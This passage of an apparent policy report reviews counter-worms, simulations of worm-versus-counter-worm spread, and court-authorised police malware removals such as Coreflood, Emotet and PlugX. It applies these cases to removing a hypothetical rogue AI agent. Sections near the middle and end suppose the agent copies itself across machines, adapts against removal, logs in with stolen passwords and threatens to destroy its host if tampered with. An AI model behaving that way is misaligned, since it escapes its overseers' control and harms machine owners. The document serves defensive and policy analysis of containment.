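Cheese entered only machines that had a backdoor of the kind Lion left, and then closed it. This was a better rule for choosing targets than Welchia's, because a machine with that backdoor had very probably already been broken into. Cheese still had to search for such machines, and one administrator on the same mailing list complained of a sudden flood of connection attempts. *The "cheese" Worm* (2001), from the security response centre CERT/CC, reports that each copy kept searching until something killed it.

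It also didn't repair the flaw that had let Lion in. eWeek's *Crackers* pointed out that owners would still have to rebuild their servers from scratch, because nobody could know what else had entered them. Owners would have to do the same after a rogue agent, and a remover that changes files may make it harder to tell what the agent did.

Code Green, written against Code Red, may never have spread. LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching* reports that Code Green's author posted the code to a mailing list on 1 September 2001 for others to assemble and run, and disclaimed responsibility for any damage. Another programmer posted a similar program, CRclean, after deliberately breaking it. Friederichs said Code Green was released in July 2001, but Weaver and Ellis list it among counter-worms that were written, separately from those that were released. These accounts give no count of machines for either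 Cheese or Code Green, so they are better evidence of the programmers' caution than of the worms' results.

### Wifatch and Hajime

Later counter-worms targeted household devices such as routers and cameras, whose owners rarely notice an infection. Criminals were taking over these devices to build botnets, networks of hijacked machines under one person's control. Linux.Wifatch was designed to keep them out. A researcher first noticed it on his home router in 2014, and Symantec (2015) estimated that it was running on tens of thousands of devices.

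Wifatch got into devices mostly through weak passwords. It removed other hostile programs, shut off the remote login service and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the device's software. It could set some security camera recorders that it could not defend properly to restart every week, which would clear out hostile programs but also interrupt the recorder. Symantec watched the network of infected devices for months and saw no malicious use of it.

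That counts as a success, even if nobody measured how many attacks it prevented. There may be other successes that nobody knows of. Wifatch was discovered because one researcher looked into odd behaviour on his router, while Welchia was noticed because it stopped check-in desks. The published cases probably include too many failures because disruptive worms are easier to notice, although a quiet worm could also do harm that nobody traces to it.

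Wifatch's developers stayed anonymous but answered questions after Symantec wrote about them. They accepted that an ethical program should ask before acting, and admitted that theirs did not. They felt bad about using other people's devices but thought that saving bandwidth and electricity and preventing the theft of money outweighed this. Wifatch's backdoors obeyed only commands signed with the developers' cryptographic key. Asked whether owners could trust them, the developers said no, because someone might steal the key or, more likely, find a bug that let anybody in. They advised owners to secure their devices.

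Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, was larger and harder to stop. It competed for the same devices as Mirai, a botnet that had just carried out some of the largest attacks then on record. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) reported that Hajime displayed a signed message from its author about every ten minutes: "Just a white hat, securing some systems". It blocked four routes that attackers were known to use. SecurityWeek's *Hajime IoT Worm Appears to be Work of White Hat Hacker* gave an early estimate of 130,000 to 185,000 infected devices.

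The best measurements come from Herwig, Harvey and colleagues in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019). They contacted copies of Hajime directly for four months in 2018 and counted them by their cryptographic keys, since one device may have several internet addresses over time. About 40,000 copies were active at any moment. When Hajime's author gave it a new way into one make of router that March, the number roughly doubled within two days. It peaked at 95,746 in May after another such addition, but Hajime had not launched any attacks.

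Its protection did not last long on any one device. Symantec explained that the changes were only in working memory, so a restart brought back the original weaknesses, and the next worm to arrive might be Mirai. Herwig and colleagues found that half of the copies lasted no more than about five hours, which they took as a sign that devices were restarting and being reinfected. A lasting repair needed new software from the manufacturer, which is different for every model and sometimes requires physical access to the device.

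Hajime's copies passed instructions to one another through a public network that people also use to share files with BitTorrent, so there was no command server to seize. Most copies looked for updates once a day, so the author, and only the author, could change nearly all of them within about a day and could presumably have told them to halt. Herwig and colleagues considered several ways to shut Hajime down from outside and found none that would work satisfactorily without harming the file-sharing network. Blocking the infected addresses could cut off innocent users.

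A stop signal therefore protects owners only if someone answerable to them can send it. Hajime's author was anonymous, and the researchers could only guess that the operation began in the Netherlands. If the author had lost the key or lost interest, the copies would have kept spreading. The author could also have used the same channel to deliver an attack, so tens of thousands of owners depended on the author's continued goodwill.

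### BrickerBot

In November 2016, BrickerBot's author, who used the names the Doctor and the Janit0r, began trying to keep devices out of Mirai, even if that meant destroying them. The program first tried to secure a device without damaging it, and if that failed, it made the device temporarily or permanently unusable, according to Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims* (2017). Bleeping Computer's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* reported that it did this by overwriting the device's storage with random data. BrickerBot may not be a worm in Spafford's sense, since a ruined device can't pass on a copy, but it too acted on strangers' machines to keep another program off them.

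BrickerBot's author claimed to have disabled two million devices by April 2017 and ten million by December. No one else has confirmed either number. *BrickerBot*, from the security company F5, called ten million barely a blip beside the 8.4 billion connected devices then in use, but most of those were never at risk from Mirai. Herwig and colleagues cite an estimate that Mirai held some 200,000 to 300,000 devices for much of 2016. If the ten million figure is true, BrickerBot disabled at least thirty devices for each one that Mirai held then, and many of them might never have taken part in an attack.

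Owners had to replace the devices that BrickerBot disabled, and F5 noted that the replacements might be just as insecure. Some people also lost their internet connection. Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* reports that BrickerBot's author published a list of outages it had caused at internet providers. Welchia at least offered the owner a patch. BrickerBot made owners pay to protect other people from attacks that their devices might have joined, and a counter-agent that wiped a machine to stop a rogue agent would do the same.

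F5 saw a lull in attacks on such devices during 2017 and suggested that BrickerBot or Hajime might be the reason, but it lacked the data to tell. SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations* reported that BrickerBot's author called the project a "technical success" on retiring that December. The author also put the program's code online. According to Slashdot, the code was said to exploit at least one flaw that had no patch, which criminals could now use against the devices that still worked.

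## Simulations of a counter-worm released against a spreading worm

Speed is the best argument for letting a counter-agent spread. Some worms have spread much faster than people could respond. Shakkottai and Srikant note in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* that the Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A counter-worm also spreads by copying itself, so it might keep pace where a person working through a list of machines could not. But it starts after the worm does, and in the 2000s several groups of researchers used equations and simulations to work out whether it could catch up.

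### A head start of five doublings

Weaver and Ellis simulated a hostile worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines scattered across the internet's about 4.3 billion addresses. Each copy of the worm tried 200 addresses a second. They released a counter-worm from a single machine when the hostile worm held 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the vulnerable machines. The counter-worm spread at the same speed as the hostile one.

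At the three later release points, the counter-worm made almost no difference. At 0.01 per cent, it protected less than 3 per cent of the machines in the median of 100 runs. Even a counter-worm released at the same moment as its target could be expected to save only half the machines.

A hostile worm that starts on one machine reaches 30 machines, or 0.01 per cent of the total, after nearly five doublings. If the counter-worm then starts from one machine and doubles at the same rate, the hostile worm stays about thirty times larger until no vulnerable machines are left. The counter-worm ends up with an average of roughly one machine in 31, or 3.2 per cent, but a typical run comes out lower because a few lucky runs pull the average up. If the hostile worm already holds 10 per cent, or 30,000 machines, the counter-worm saves about nine on average.

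A worm spreading at the speed Weaver and Ellis chose takes only about four minutes to get from one machine to thirty. A team that noticed the worm, prepared a counter-worm and released it within those four minutes would still lose about 97 per cent of the machines.

The counter-worm would not reduce the load on the network either. Once the two worms had divided up all 300,000 machines, their copies would together try 60 million addresses a second, however many machines each worm held, unless the counter-worm had a rule for when to stop searching. Weaver and Ellis similarly argue that a counter-worm released alongside Slammer, whose traffic overloaded networks, would have been just as disruptive until it stopped spreading.

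These results depend heavily on the two worms being equally fast. Weaver and Ellis defend this assumption by pointing out that the hostile worm's author can use any technique that would speed up the counter-worm. That is true, but hostile authors don't always use the fastest techniques. Welchia seems to have overtaken the slower Blaster despite starting a week later.

The results also imply that a machine stays with whichever worm reaches it first. Weaver and Ellis think this is realistic because attackers often close the flaw they came in through. A careful administrator tests a patch before installing it, but a worm's author has little reason to care whether a patch breaks something else, so they might close other flaws too. A counter-worm that relies on publicly known flaws would then be unable to get in. Weaver and Ellis concede that central updates can't reliably recover such a machine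 either, since hostile programs often disable the software that receives updates.

Releasing a counter-worm within minutes would probably mean letting a detector trigger it automatically. The best detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of raised a false alarm slightly more than once a day. A false alarm that only blocks some traffic temporarily may be tolerable, but one that releases a worm could be catastrophic.

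### If the counter-worm can clear infected machines

Counter-worms do much better in models that let them take machines back. In Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, the counter-worms are "predators" that hunt viruses, a word the two researchers also use for worms. A predator makes copies of itself only after it has removed a virus, so predators stop multiplying when there is nothing left to find. The model is a pair of equations borrowed from biology, where *x* is the number of infected machines and *y* is the number of predators:

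d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *axy*

d*y*/d*t* = *bxy*

Each infected machine infects *r* others per hour. Predators remove infections faster when there are more predators or more infected machines, because the two meet more often. The number *a* sets how readily a predator finds a given infected machine, and *b* sets how fast predators multiply as a result of these encounters. The virus grows almost freely at first, but once there are more than *r*/*a* predators, they remove infections faster than the virus can create them, and it dies out.

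Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001. Toyoizumi and Kara calculated that releasing predator programs against it could have kept the combined number of viruses and predators to about 2,000 worldwide.

That large improvement depends on the value of *a*, which Toyoizumi and Kara assumed rather than measured. They set it at 1/100, so each predator has about a 1 per cent chance per hour of finding any particular infected machine. Each copy of Code Red infected about two machines an hour out of some 360,000, so its chance of infecting any particular machine was about one in 180,000 per hour. The predators are therefore some 1,800 times better at searching than the worm they chase. Toyoizumi and Kara describe *a* as small compared with the virus's growth rate, but the comparison is misleading because the two numbers have different units.

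Some advantage is plausible because the traffic an infected machine sends reveals the infection, and Toyoizumi and Kara suggest that predators could look for that traffic. But they offer no evidence for an advantage of this size.

They also worried about traffic. They assumed that a predator burdens the network as much as a virus does, and warned of a "serious outbreak of predators" if predators multiplied too quickly. The equations include no way to remove predators, so their number is highest when the last virus disappears, and someone would then have to get rid of them.

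Another way to improve the odds is to prepare the counter-worm faster. Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004), in *WORM vs. WORM*, proposed turning a hostile worm into one that removes the original. They simulated this for Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, using several ways of spreading, and reported that the method was effective. They also examined its effect on the network and discussed limitations they called important.

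In *Modeling and Analysis of Worm Interactions (War of the Worms)*, Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy tested how much a delay in releasing the counter-worm matters. They simulated 1,000 vulnerable machines and two worms modelled on Slammer, including the congestion from the worms' traffic. Their assumptions favoured the counter-worm, which always recognised its target, removed it, and patched the machine at once without a restart. Even so, when both worms were equally fast and started together, the hostile one infected up to 35 per cent of the machines at some point. The counter-worm had to be released within half a second to keep that figure below 50 per cent.

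The half second should not be taken literally, because every address in the simulation belonged to a vulnerable machine. The worms therefore spread much faster than they would on the real internet, where most attempts fail. A faster counter-worm did far better, but at equal speed the simulated counter-worm gained little from being able to clear infected machines. Weaver and Ellis's counter-worm saved half the machines when it started level with the worm. Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy's kept about two thirds from ever being infected and cleaned up the rest. That is better, but a worm that steals or deletes files may have done its damage before the cleanup.

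### Compared with blocking the worm

*Comparing passive and active worm defenses* (Liljenstam and Nicol, 2004) used epidemic equations, extended to include connections between networks, to compare counter-worms with measures that only block or slow a worm. Filters that recognise the worm's own messages prevented more infections than counter-worms did if enough networks used them. When fewer networks used filters, or the filters could only block particular addresses, a counter-worm could do better if it was released quickly and aggressively enough.

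Shakkottai and Srikant summarise a numerical comparison in which filtering matched patching worms only when it covered 89 per cent of hosts. Nobody could count on that much coverage across the whole internet, so the comparison is probably the best support the modelling offers for counter-worms. But Welchia was so disruptive because it searched aggressively, and Liljenstam and Nicol caution that counter-worms add traffic and increase the risk of failures.

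*Counter-Attacks for Cybersecurity Threats* (Hoskins, Liu and Relkuntwar, 2005), a student course paper, describes the same trade-off. A counter-worm that actively searches for machines is the fastest kind but puts the most load on the network. One that waits until an infected machine attacks it, and then cleans only that machine, causes very little extra traffic. But it would do nothing about a rogue agent that never attacked the machine where it was waiting.

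*Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* compares such methods by the number of machines they protect, the total bandwidth they and the worm use, and the peak rate of scanning on the network. Because these methods act without the owner's knowledge, the paper suggests that their immediate use may be on dedicated networks belonging to one company or government agency. The owner of such a network can consent for every machine on it, but can also send them all an update, so there is much less need for a counter-worm.

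### Sending updates instead

Weaver and Ellis base their argument for central distribution on this point, and they extend it to counter-worms that enter only with permission. In one version of a proposal called Nematodes, the counter-worm would enter only machines carrying a token that permits it. Someone has to put the token on each machine first, and could at the same time install a small program that accepts patches and network filters from a central system.

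They argue that such a system can be faster than any worm. It doesn't have to search for machines, because it already has their addresses. It can keep connections open in advance and send the same data to all of them at once. A company can also block any machine that isn't running the update program from its network. The system requires extra software, a way to test patches, and rules that apply across the whole organisation, but a well-run company needs most of this anyway.

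Shakkottai and Srikant's results complicate the claim about speed. They modelled a worm like Code Red among 360,000 machines that all subscribed to a patching service. In one version, a fixed group of servers sent out about 7,800 patches every 33 minutes, a rate calculated from records of the Code Red outbreak. In the other, any machine that had the patch could pass it to a machine that asked for it, which would check the patch against a short code from the provider before installing it.

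| How the patch spreads | Most machines infected at once | Time to clear the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed group of servers | about 230,000 | about 25 hours |
| Machines share it, as fast as the worm spreads | about 110,000 | about 14 hours |
| Machines share it, twice as fast as the worm spreads | about 1,800 | about 5 hours |

The servers fail because they send patches at a constant rate while the worm grows exponentially. By the time they have reached a sizeable share of the machines, most of the rest are infected. When machines share the patch, it grows exponentially too, and even a modest advantage in speed greatly reduces the peak number of infections. If the patch spreads γ times as fast as the worm, with γ greater than one, the peak grows in proportion to *N*^(1/γ), where *N* is the number of machines. For a patch twice as fast as the worm, the peak grows with the square root of *N*.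 Slowing the worm, for instance by limiting how many new connections a machine can open, helps as much as speeding up the patch.

These figures assume that sharing began early, when only 25 machines were infected and 10 already had the patch, and that infected machines accepted the patch as readily as healthy ones. Shakkottai and Srikant also estimated that learning of a worm like Code Red within about 1.4 hours would require monitoring around 28,000 of the 360,000 machines.

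Shakkottai and Srikant point out that the same equations describe a patching worm. The mathematics is the same whether a machine requests the patch or has it forced in through a flaw. Patching is fast because each patched machine helps patch others, and subscribers can consent to this. The model therefore supports letting a remedy spread from machine to machine, but it gives no reason to send it to machines whose owners haven't agreed. A counter-worm could reach more machines, since it might enter those that subscribe to nothing.

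In *Vigilante*, Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2008) instead let only a warning spread. Some machines on the network act as detectors, running a program and tracking what it does with data from outside. A machine that has no use for the program can run a copy as a decoy. If incoming data is about to take control of the program, the detector stops the attack and writes an alert containing what another machine would need to reproduce it.

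Each machine that receives the alert replays the attack in a sealed-off test environment. If the attack works, this confirms that the machine's own software has the flaw, and the machine analyses how the attack got through and builds its own filter to block messages that would follow the same path. If the attack fails, the machine ignores the alert. A false or malicious warning therefore can't trigger a filter, and no machine has to trust the sender.

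Vigilante addresses two problems with counter-worms. Each machine checks a detector's claim before acting on it, so a detector's mistake doesn't trigger action on thousands of machines. Machines also don't run anyone else's remedy, whereas the Altos at Xerox ran a program without being able to check whether it was faulty. In tests on real worms and simulations of whole outbreaks, Costa and colleagues found that Vigilante could contain fast worms even when only a small fraction of vulnerable machines could detect them. But it prevents infections rather than removing them, and owners have to install it beforehand.

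### What changes when the target is an AI agent

The simulated worms were small and identical, and they spread among thousands of machines. A rogue agent may be on fewer machines, perhaps four hundred or only four. At the rate Shakkottai and Srikant used for their servers, sending a removal tool to four hundred machines would take less than two minutes. The delay would come from finding the owners and getting their agreement, and none of these models includes those steps.

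The assumption of equal speed may not hold either. The simulated copies of Slammer were 404 bytes long, while the weights of a leading open model come to about a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A counter-agent consisting of only a short script could easily spread faster than an agent that copied its weights to every machine, so Weaver and Ellis's result is too pessimistic for that case. But an agent that slow also gives people time to work from a list.

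An agent that copied only its loops, not its model, could spread much faster, but if the model ran on rented computing, the supplier could stop every copy at once. In Toyoizumi and Kara's equations, that would amount to setting *r* to zero without releasing any predators. The equations also treat every infected machine as equally important, so a counter-agent that cleared 390 of 400 machines would look like a success even if the ten it missed were running the model.

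The simulated worms never changed their behaviour in response to the counter-worm. An AI agent might notice that it was losing machines and close the flaw the counter-agent was using, or switch to stolen passwords. Vigilante would not detect an agent that logged in with a valid password, because no program would be misusing the data it received. Hoskins and colleagues speculated that a worm's author might respond to counter-attacks by making the worm threaten to destroy its host if anyone tampered with it. An AI agent might come up with that threat on its own. A counter-agent that was itself an AI could adapt too, but the rates on both sides would then keep changing, and equations with fixed rates could not predict which side would win.

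## Police and court removals that did not spread

A counter-worm has to search for infected machines, and most of Welchia's damage came from its search. Police can often avoid searching, because many hostile programs connect to a command server, the computer that sends them instructions. The police take over that server or redirect its traffic to one of their own. When an infected machine connects, the police server sends it a command to stop or delete the hostile program. The machine doesn't pass the command on, and its owner usually doesn't know this has happened.

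This method also identifies infected machines more reliably than Welchia's search for a flaw did. Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other hostile software, carried a list of its servers and the keys for communicating with them. Newman (2021), an FBI agent, explained in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that only infected computers could communicate successfully with those servers. Successful communication therefore showed that a machine was infected.

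### Coreflood: stopping without consent, deleting with it

In April 2011 the FBI used this method against Coreflood, a program that recorded what people typed so that criminals could commit fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* gives the number of infected computers as more than two million in its subtitle and hundreds of thousands in its text. The larger figure may have included machines that had since been cleaned.

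The government filed a civil complaint and obtained a temporary restraining order against the operation of the Coreflood botnet. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the court let the government seize 29 domain names used to control the botnet and redirect their traffic to a substitute server controlled by the FBI. That server could send infected computers a command to stop running Coreflood. According to eWeek's *FBI Shuts Down Coreflood Botnet, Zombies Transmitting Financial Data*, this did not require the computer owners' permission.

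The FBI stopped Coreflood without the owners' consent, but the stop command left the program on their machines, as CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI* noted. The FBI asked for consent before deleting it, and by June 2011 had sent about 19,000 deletion commands to computers belonging to 24 identifiable victims. Krebs on Security reported that all 24 had consented in writing and that none had noticed any unintended effects.

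There is good reason to treat stopping a program differently from deleting it, because the computer's owner can reverse a stop command. According to Krebs on Security, the FBI promised to tell the owners it identified how to "opt out" if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. Hardly anyone would want that, but an owner might want to keep the program as evidence of a theft, which deletion would prevent.

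The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* reported that the American part of the Coreflood botnet shrank by nearly 90 per cent after the program was stopped, and gave two reasons. Once Coreflood had stopped running, it could no longer update itself to evade antivirus software. The FBI and internet providers had also contacted victims, who then removed it from thousands of computers. One hospital network had Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the program had stopped, the hospital network's staff could investigate and repair the damage instead of rushing to prevent further losses.

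The same approach might work for the four hundred machines in the earlier example. If someone could stop the rogue agent on all of them, the owners could remove it when they were ready, and nobody would need to delete anything without asking them.

### One warrant for the whole country

Computers infected with Coreflood were spread across the country, but at the time a federal judge could generally approve searches only within one court district. A 2016 amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows a judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred to issue a single warrant for remote access to machines inside or outside that district. In botnet cases, the investigation must concern computer damage that violates the main federal hacking law, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts.

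The law treats a program as damaging a computer if it makes the data or software there less trustworthy or harder to use. A hostile program's unauthorised presence is therefore enough, and investigators don't have to show that it broke anything. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, which concerned a program called PlugX, relied on this definition.

The part of the rule that the FBI agent cited lets officers search a machine and "seize or copy" information, but doesn't mention deleting anything. The FBI argues that deleting a hostile program is part of seizing it, and judges accepted this in nine successive PlugX warrants. This is a slightly odd use of "seize", since police usually keep what they seize.

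Officers must also make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose property they searched, by any means likely to reach that person. A judge can let them delay this notice. Officers meet the duty even if they try and fail to reach the owner, which matters because the police may know only an owner's internet address.

### Emotet: a police file on the victims' machines

In January 2021 police in several countries took over the servers behind Emotet, malware that had been on some 1.6 million computers at some point since the previous April. One police force replaced a file on an Emotet server with its own, and infected machines downloaded it as a routine Emotet update. According to Newman, the police file changed Emotet's encryption keys and replaced its list of servers with police servers, which cut the criminals off. It didn't remove ransomware or password-stealing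 programs that Emotet had already installed.

The FBI may not have needed an American warrant, because foreign police had placed the file on a server overseas. Newman applied for one "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court later decided that the two forces were acting jointly.

It was the fourth such warrant, because the police file was reaching computers slowly. A machine received the file only if it was switched on and contacted a server that held it. In just over three weeks, about 2,000 American computers had received it, out of more than 45,000 that appeared to have Emotet. The larger number was based on internet addresses and may be too high, but most of the machines had still not received the file after three weeks, and a rogue agent could do a lot in that time.

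Emotet's network changed constantly, so it was hard to describe to a court in advance. *Gefangen im Netz?* (Bertram, 2022), a presentation by a Frankfurt prosecutor, describes a "hybrid" court order that combined seizure with technical measures and also covered systems that investigators discovered later. The operation redirected more than 50,000 systems to servers set up to preserve evidence. The authorities sent the systems' addresses to national computer emergency teams so that internet providers could be identified and warn their customers.

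Like Welchia, the police file had a date built into it. On 25 April 2021 it ended Emotet's processes and prevented them from restarting, but left the Emotet file in quarantine on the machine. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reported that the removal was timed for 1 p.m. by each computer's clock. SecurityWeek put the number of computers at roughly a million, but that appears to be the size of the whole botnet, so Bertram's figure is a better guide to how many the police reached.

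Emotet's victims had police software on their computers for up to three months. This was more intrusive than Coreflood's stop command, although the software sent the police only technical information such as the machine's address.

### Retadup and Qakbot

In 2019 French gendarmes used a similar method against Retadup, a worm that mainly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Avast found a flaw in the way the worm communicated with its command server. With the approval of French prosecutors, the gendarmes replaced that server with one whose replies made the worm delete itself, so the remedy did not have to spread. Avast counted about 850,000 infected machines, many of them in Latin America.

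The operation against Qakbot in August 2023 was similar in size. Criminals had used Qakbot to deliver ransomware, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* counted more than 700,000 infected computers, including more than 200,000 in the United States. Courthouse News reported that the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic through its own servers and used them to make the infected computers download a program that uninstalled Qakbot. As with Emotet, the operation did not remove other malware that Qakbot had already installed.

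The FBI sent its own uninstaller to the computers under a search warrant, without asking the owners first. Twelve years earlier, it had sought written consent before deleting a program.

### The Exchange servers: working from a list

Police don't always need a command server to remove malicious code. In early 2021, hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small scripts that let them get back in later. Microsoft published a patch in March, and many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds remained in the United States at the end of the month.

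Lowery and McIntyre (2021) published a redacted version of the FBI's warrant application in *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents*. In it, an FBI agent asked to copy each listed web shell as evidence and then send a command through the shell telling the server to delete it. Because the application listed the web shells, the judge could see exactly where the FBI intended to act. The FBI had tested the command on its own server, where it affected no other files, and had briefed an outside expert.

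The FBI removed the web shells from hundreds of computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* stressed that the operation did not patch the flaws or look for other hacking tools. If an owner did nothing afterwards, attackers could break in again by the same route. But unlike Welchia's author, the FBI left the decision about patching to the owners.

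### PlugX: each country decides

PlugX lets hackers control a computer remotely. The FBI attributes the version in this case to Mustang Panda, a group it believes the Chinese government pays. This version copied itself onto USB drives and from there onto other computers, so it could reach networks with no internet connection.

Each copy contacted the same internet address for instructions. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired that address for $7 (The Hacker News, 2024). Two of its researchers, Aimé and Meslay (2024), reported in *Unplugging PlugX* that between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted Sekoia's address every day. Over six months they counted more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, although many machines must have changed address in that time.

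Sekoia bought the address for what Aimé and Meslay called the price of a beer, and could now send commands to all these computers. Anyone else could have bought it and put the abandoned botnet to new use, which Aimé and Meslay gave as a reason for removing PlugX.

Sekoia considered two ways to remove PlugX. It could use PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, which would clean the computer but not an infected USB drive, so the drive could reinfect the computer the next time someone used it. Or it could send a small program to clean both the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time. PlugX hid the owner's files in a concealed folder on the drive. The program would move them back and delete the copies of files that PlugX had collected on the drive to steal.

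Aimé and Meslay called this second approach "very intrusive", because it changed the folders on the drive and deleted data. It also could not have cleaned a drive that wasn't plugged in. A drive may belong to someone other than the computer's owner, so permission to clean the computer might not have covered the drive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that, to reduce the risks, the campaign mostly used the built-in command.

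That seems the right choice, but it left a known way for the worm to return. Someone removing a rogue agent would face the same choice with backups, cloud storage and other accounts that the agent had been able to reach. A more thorough search would involve more of the owner's property.

Sekoia let the authorities in each country decide whether to send either command because, The Record reported, the company's researchers were worried about the legal problems of a widespread removal. Aimé and Meslay called this "sovereign disinfection". Sekoia built a website where officials could see the infections in their country and select the networks or addresses to clean. When a machine at a selected address contacted Sekoia's server, the server sent the command and recorded it. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie supervised the work.

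Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in removal, and ten went ahead. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses, about eleven per address. Some addresses probably had several infected computers behind them, and some computers may have caught the worm again from a drive. In a December 2024 update to its report, quoted by The Hacker News, Sekoia wrote that the small number of addresses was unsurprising because the participating countries were not the most heavily infected and some had selected only certain networks.

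This case is the best available measure of how much asking permission limits a removal. Sekoia could have sent the deletion command to every machine that contacted it, but most countries never gave permission, so most of the machines kept the worm. A counter-worm would have acted without permission, regardless of any good reasons those countries had for not giving it. Sekoia asked governments to decide for all the machines on their territory, and asking each owner would have taken far longer.

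### The American part of the operation

The FBI joined the operation through the French authorities, who by then had access to the server. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server first requested the computer's internet address, and sent the deletion command only if the computer was in the United States. The FBI reported in its affidavit that it had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or send back their contents.

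Each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI kept applying for new ones from August 2024 until the ninth expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses in a year, so comparing the two figures could overstate how many machines the FBI missed.

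The PlugX warrants covered any American computer that had a particular version of PlugX and contacted a particular server. The FBI identified each computer when it connected. Judges have therefore already approved a rule for choosing machines instead of a list, and they would have to do the same for a counter-agent that directed its own spread.

The PlugX operation still differed greatly from a spreading counter-agent. Every PlugX deletion went through one server, which could record it, and switching off that server would have ended the operation at once. The judge could also reconsider the warrant every two weeks. A spreading counter-agent would act on machines that had never contacted its sender, and a judge who declined to renew the warrant would have to rely on the stop signal reaching every copy.

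### What the owners were told

Most owners learned of these removals afterwards, if at all. In the Exchange case, the FBI emailed owners whose contact details were public and asked internet providers to pass the message to the others. For PlugX, it again asked providers to notify owners, and it posted notices on its own website and the Department of Justice's. The FBI can only ask providers to contact their customers, and a customer who gets such a message may well take it for a scam.

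The FBI also asked to delay notice in the PlugX case until 11 January 2025, arguing that publicity could prompt the hackers to change the program and do more damage to the remaining victims. That argument was weak by December 2024, because French prosecutors had announced their part of the operation in July, a month before the first American warrant.

It was stronger in the Exchange case, where the hackers could have changed the web shells before the FBI reached them. The agent asked for a delay of up to thirty days, but the government announced the operation on 13 April 2021, four days after the earliest date it could have begun.

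The published accounts of these operations report no damage to anyone's computer. This is encouraging, especially compared with Welchia's record, but the accounts come mainly from the agencies that carried out the operations. Coreflood is the only case in which the FBI is known to have asked the owners for permission. Owners who didn't know about a removal would have no reason to blame the police if their computers failed afterward.

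### The critics and the government's reply

One critic quoted by Krebs on Security called the Coreflood order a "sketchy action to take". The order caused unease because Coreflood was on computers at three airports, about twenty hospitals or health care companies and a police department, and nobody could test the stop command on every combination of software those places used.

People in the industry worried about the precedent set by the Exchange operation, according to PubKGroup, a digest of government contracting news. *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code*, by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, also described the operation as new. The objection is that the servers' owners had no warning and that the next operation may go further.

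In the Exchange application, the FBI's agent pointed out that the authorities had already spent most of March warning owners about the web shells. The agent thought most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove them, because each shell had a unique name and location that made it hard to find, or because the owners lacked the skill. Meanwhile, any hacker who could use a web shell could install more hostile software.

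This is a good answer to the charge that the FBI should have asked first, but a weaker answer to the concern about precedent, where the critics have a point. Between 2011 and 2023, American courts allowed the FBI to stop a program, then to delete scripts from listed servers, and later to send an uninstaller to any infected machine that made contact. Each step was reasonable and apparently harmless, and each made the next easier to approve. A judge usually hears only from the government before issuing such a warrant, so no one represents the machines' owners.

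### New powers in Germany and Japan

After the Emotet operation, critics in Germany argued that the Federal Criminal Police Office had exceeded its legal powers. In June 2026 the government sent parliament a bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026). It would give the Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police explicit powers to redirect harmful traffic and, on the system an attack came from, to read, delete or alter the data involved, without the owner's knowledge.

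The Federal Police face strict rules if entering a private system without consent could let them collect data. There must be an urgent danger, for example to the security of the state or to the computers of a large number of people. A court must approve the action, although in an emergency a senior officer can order it and seek confirmation within three days. Officers must limit their changes to the data involved in the attack as far as possible, and undo them afterwards where they can.

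The court's order must also identify the device or connection that the police intend to enter. This would mostly rule out a counter-agent that chose its own targets, because the court could not identify a private computer that the program had not yet found. A command like PlugX's, which collects none of the owner's data, might not need an order. But a counter-agent would normally have to search a machine to find out whether the rogue agent was there.

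The bill covers data from hostile programs and "other" tools of attack, which seems broad enough to include the files of an AI agent attacking other systems. The think tank interface criticised an earlier draft for giving several agencies wider powers without fixing known problems in how Germany divides responsibility for cybersecurity. If two agencies could each send a removal command to the same machine, they would need to know about each other's plans.

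Japan passed a law on active cyber defence in May 2025. It allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable computers used in serious attacks, normally with prior approval from an independent commission. In urgent cases they can act first and report afterwards. If anyone asked for permission to release a program that spreads, a specialist commission may be better able than a local judge to question the technical plan.

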